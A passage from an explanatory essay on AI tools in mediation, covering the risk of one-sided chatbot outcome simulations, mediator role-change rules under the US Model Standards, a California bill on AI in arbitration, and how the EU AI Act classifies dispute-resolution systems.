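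The result becomes more troublesome when one party uses it to pressure the other. Ana could run a simulation and show Ben the decision only if she won. He would see an official-looking document from a respected institution, without knowing what she had uploaded or whether she had discarded earlier results. The Wolters Kluwer post warns that a richer party could use such a decision to push the other into a poor settlement, and that the Simulator lacks SCC Express's safeguard of requiring both parties to consent.

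A mediator can't stop parties from simulating outcomes with ordinary chatbots, which they already do, as the AAA acknowledges in its slides. But an AI mediator shouldn't treat a printout from one side as a neutral opinion. If Ana brings one, it could ask her to share everything she submitted to the chatbot, or offer to start again with a joint evaluation in which each party writes their own account and both receive the answer at the same time.

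### What the rules require

The American *Model Standards* allow a mediator to suggest that the parties try neutral evaluation or arbitration. She may take on another role of this kind in the same dispute only if she first explains what the change would mean and the parties consent. She may not call some other process mediation to get mediation's legal protections.

An AI that followed these rules would have to tell Ana and Ben directly, not just in its terms of use, before it switched from mediating to evaluating. It would tell them what it was about to judge, whether it would use anything from the caucuses, and whether it could go on mediating afterwards. Either of them could say no and carry on with the mediation.

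In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and the bill then went to the Assembly. It applies to arbitrators, so it would not affect a mediator who only predicts a result.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is broader. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Providers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy standards. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

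The Act's introductory text limits the category to dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI that drafts binding awards clearly fits. A mediation service that predicts court results probably fits too if its users sign enforceable settlements, though a provider might argue otherwise because the prediction itself isn't binding. An AI that only transcribes or translates messages would normally be exempt, because the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks.

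The category also depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A company that sells an AI for settling deposit disputes can't easily deny that this is its purpose. But if Ben asks a general chatbot whether he treated Ana badly, no dispute-resolution procedure is under way and the answer has no legal effect. The Act generally requires the provider to make sure he knows he is talking to an AI, but the high-risk rules don't require anyone to check whether its verdict on Ana is fair.
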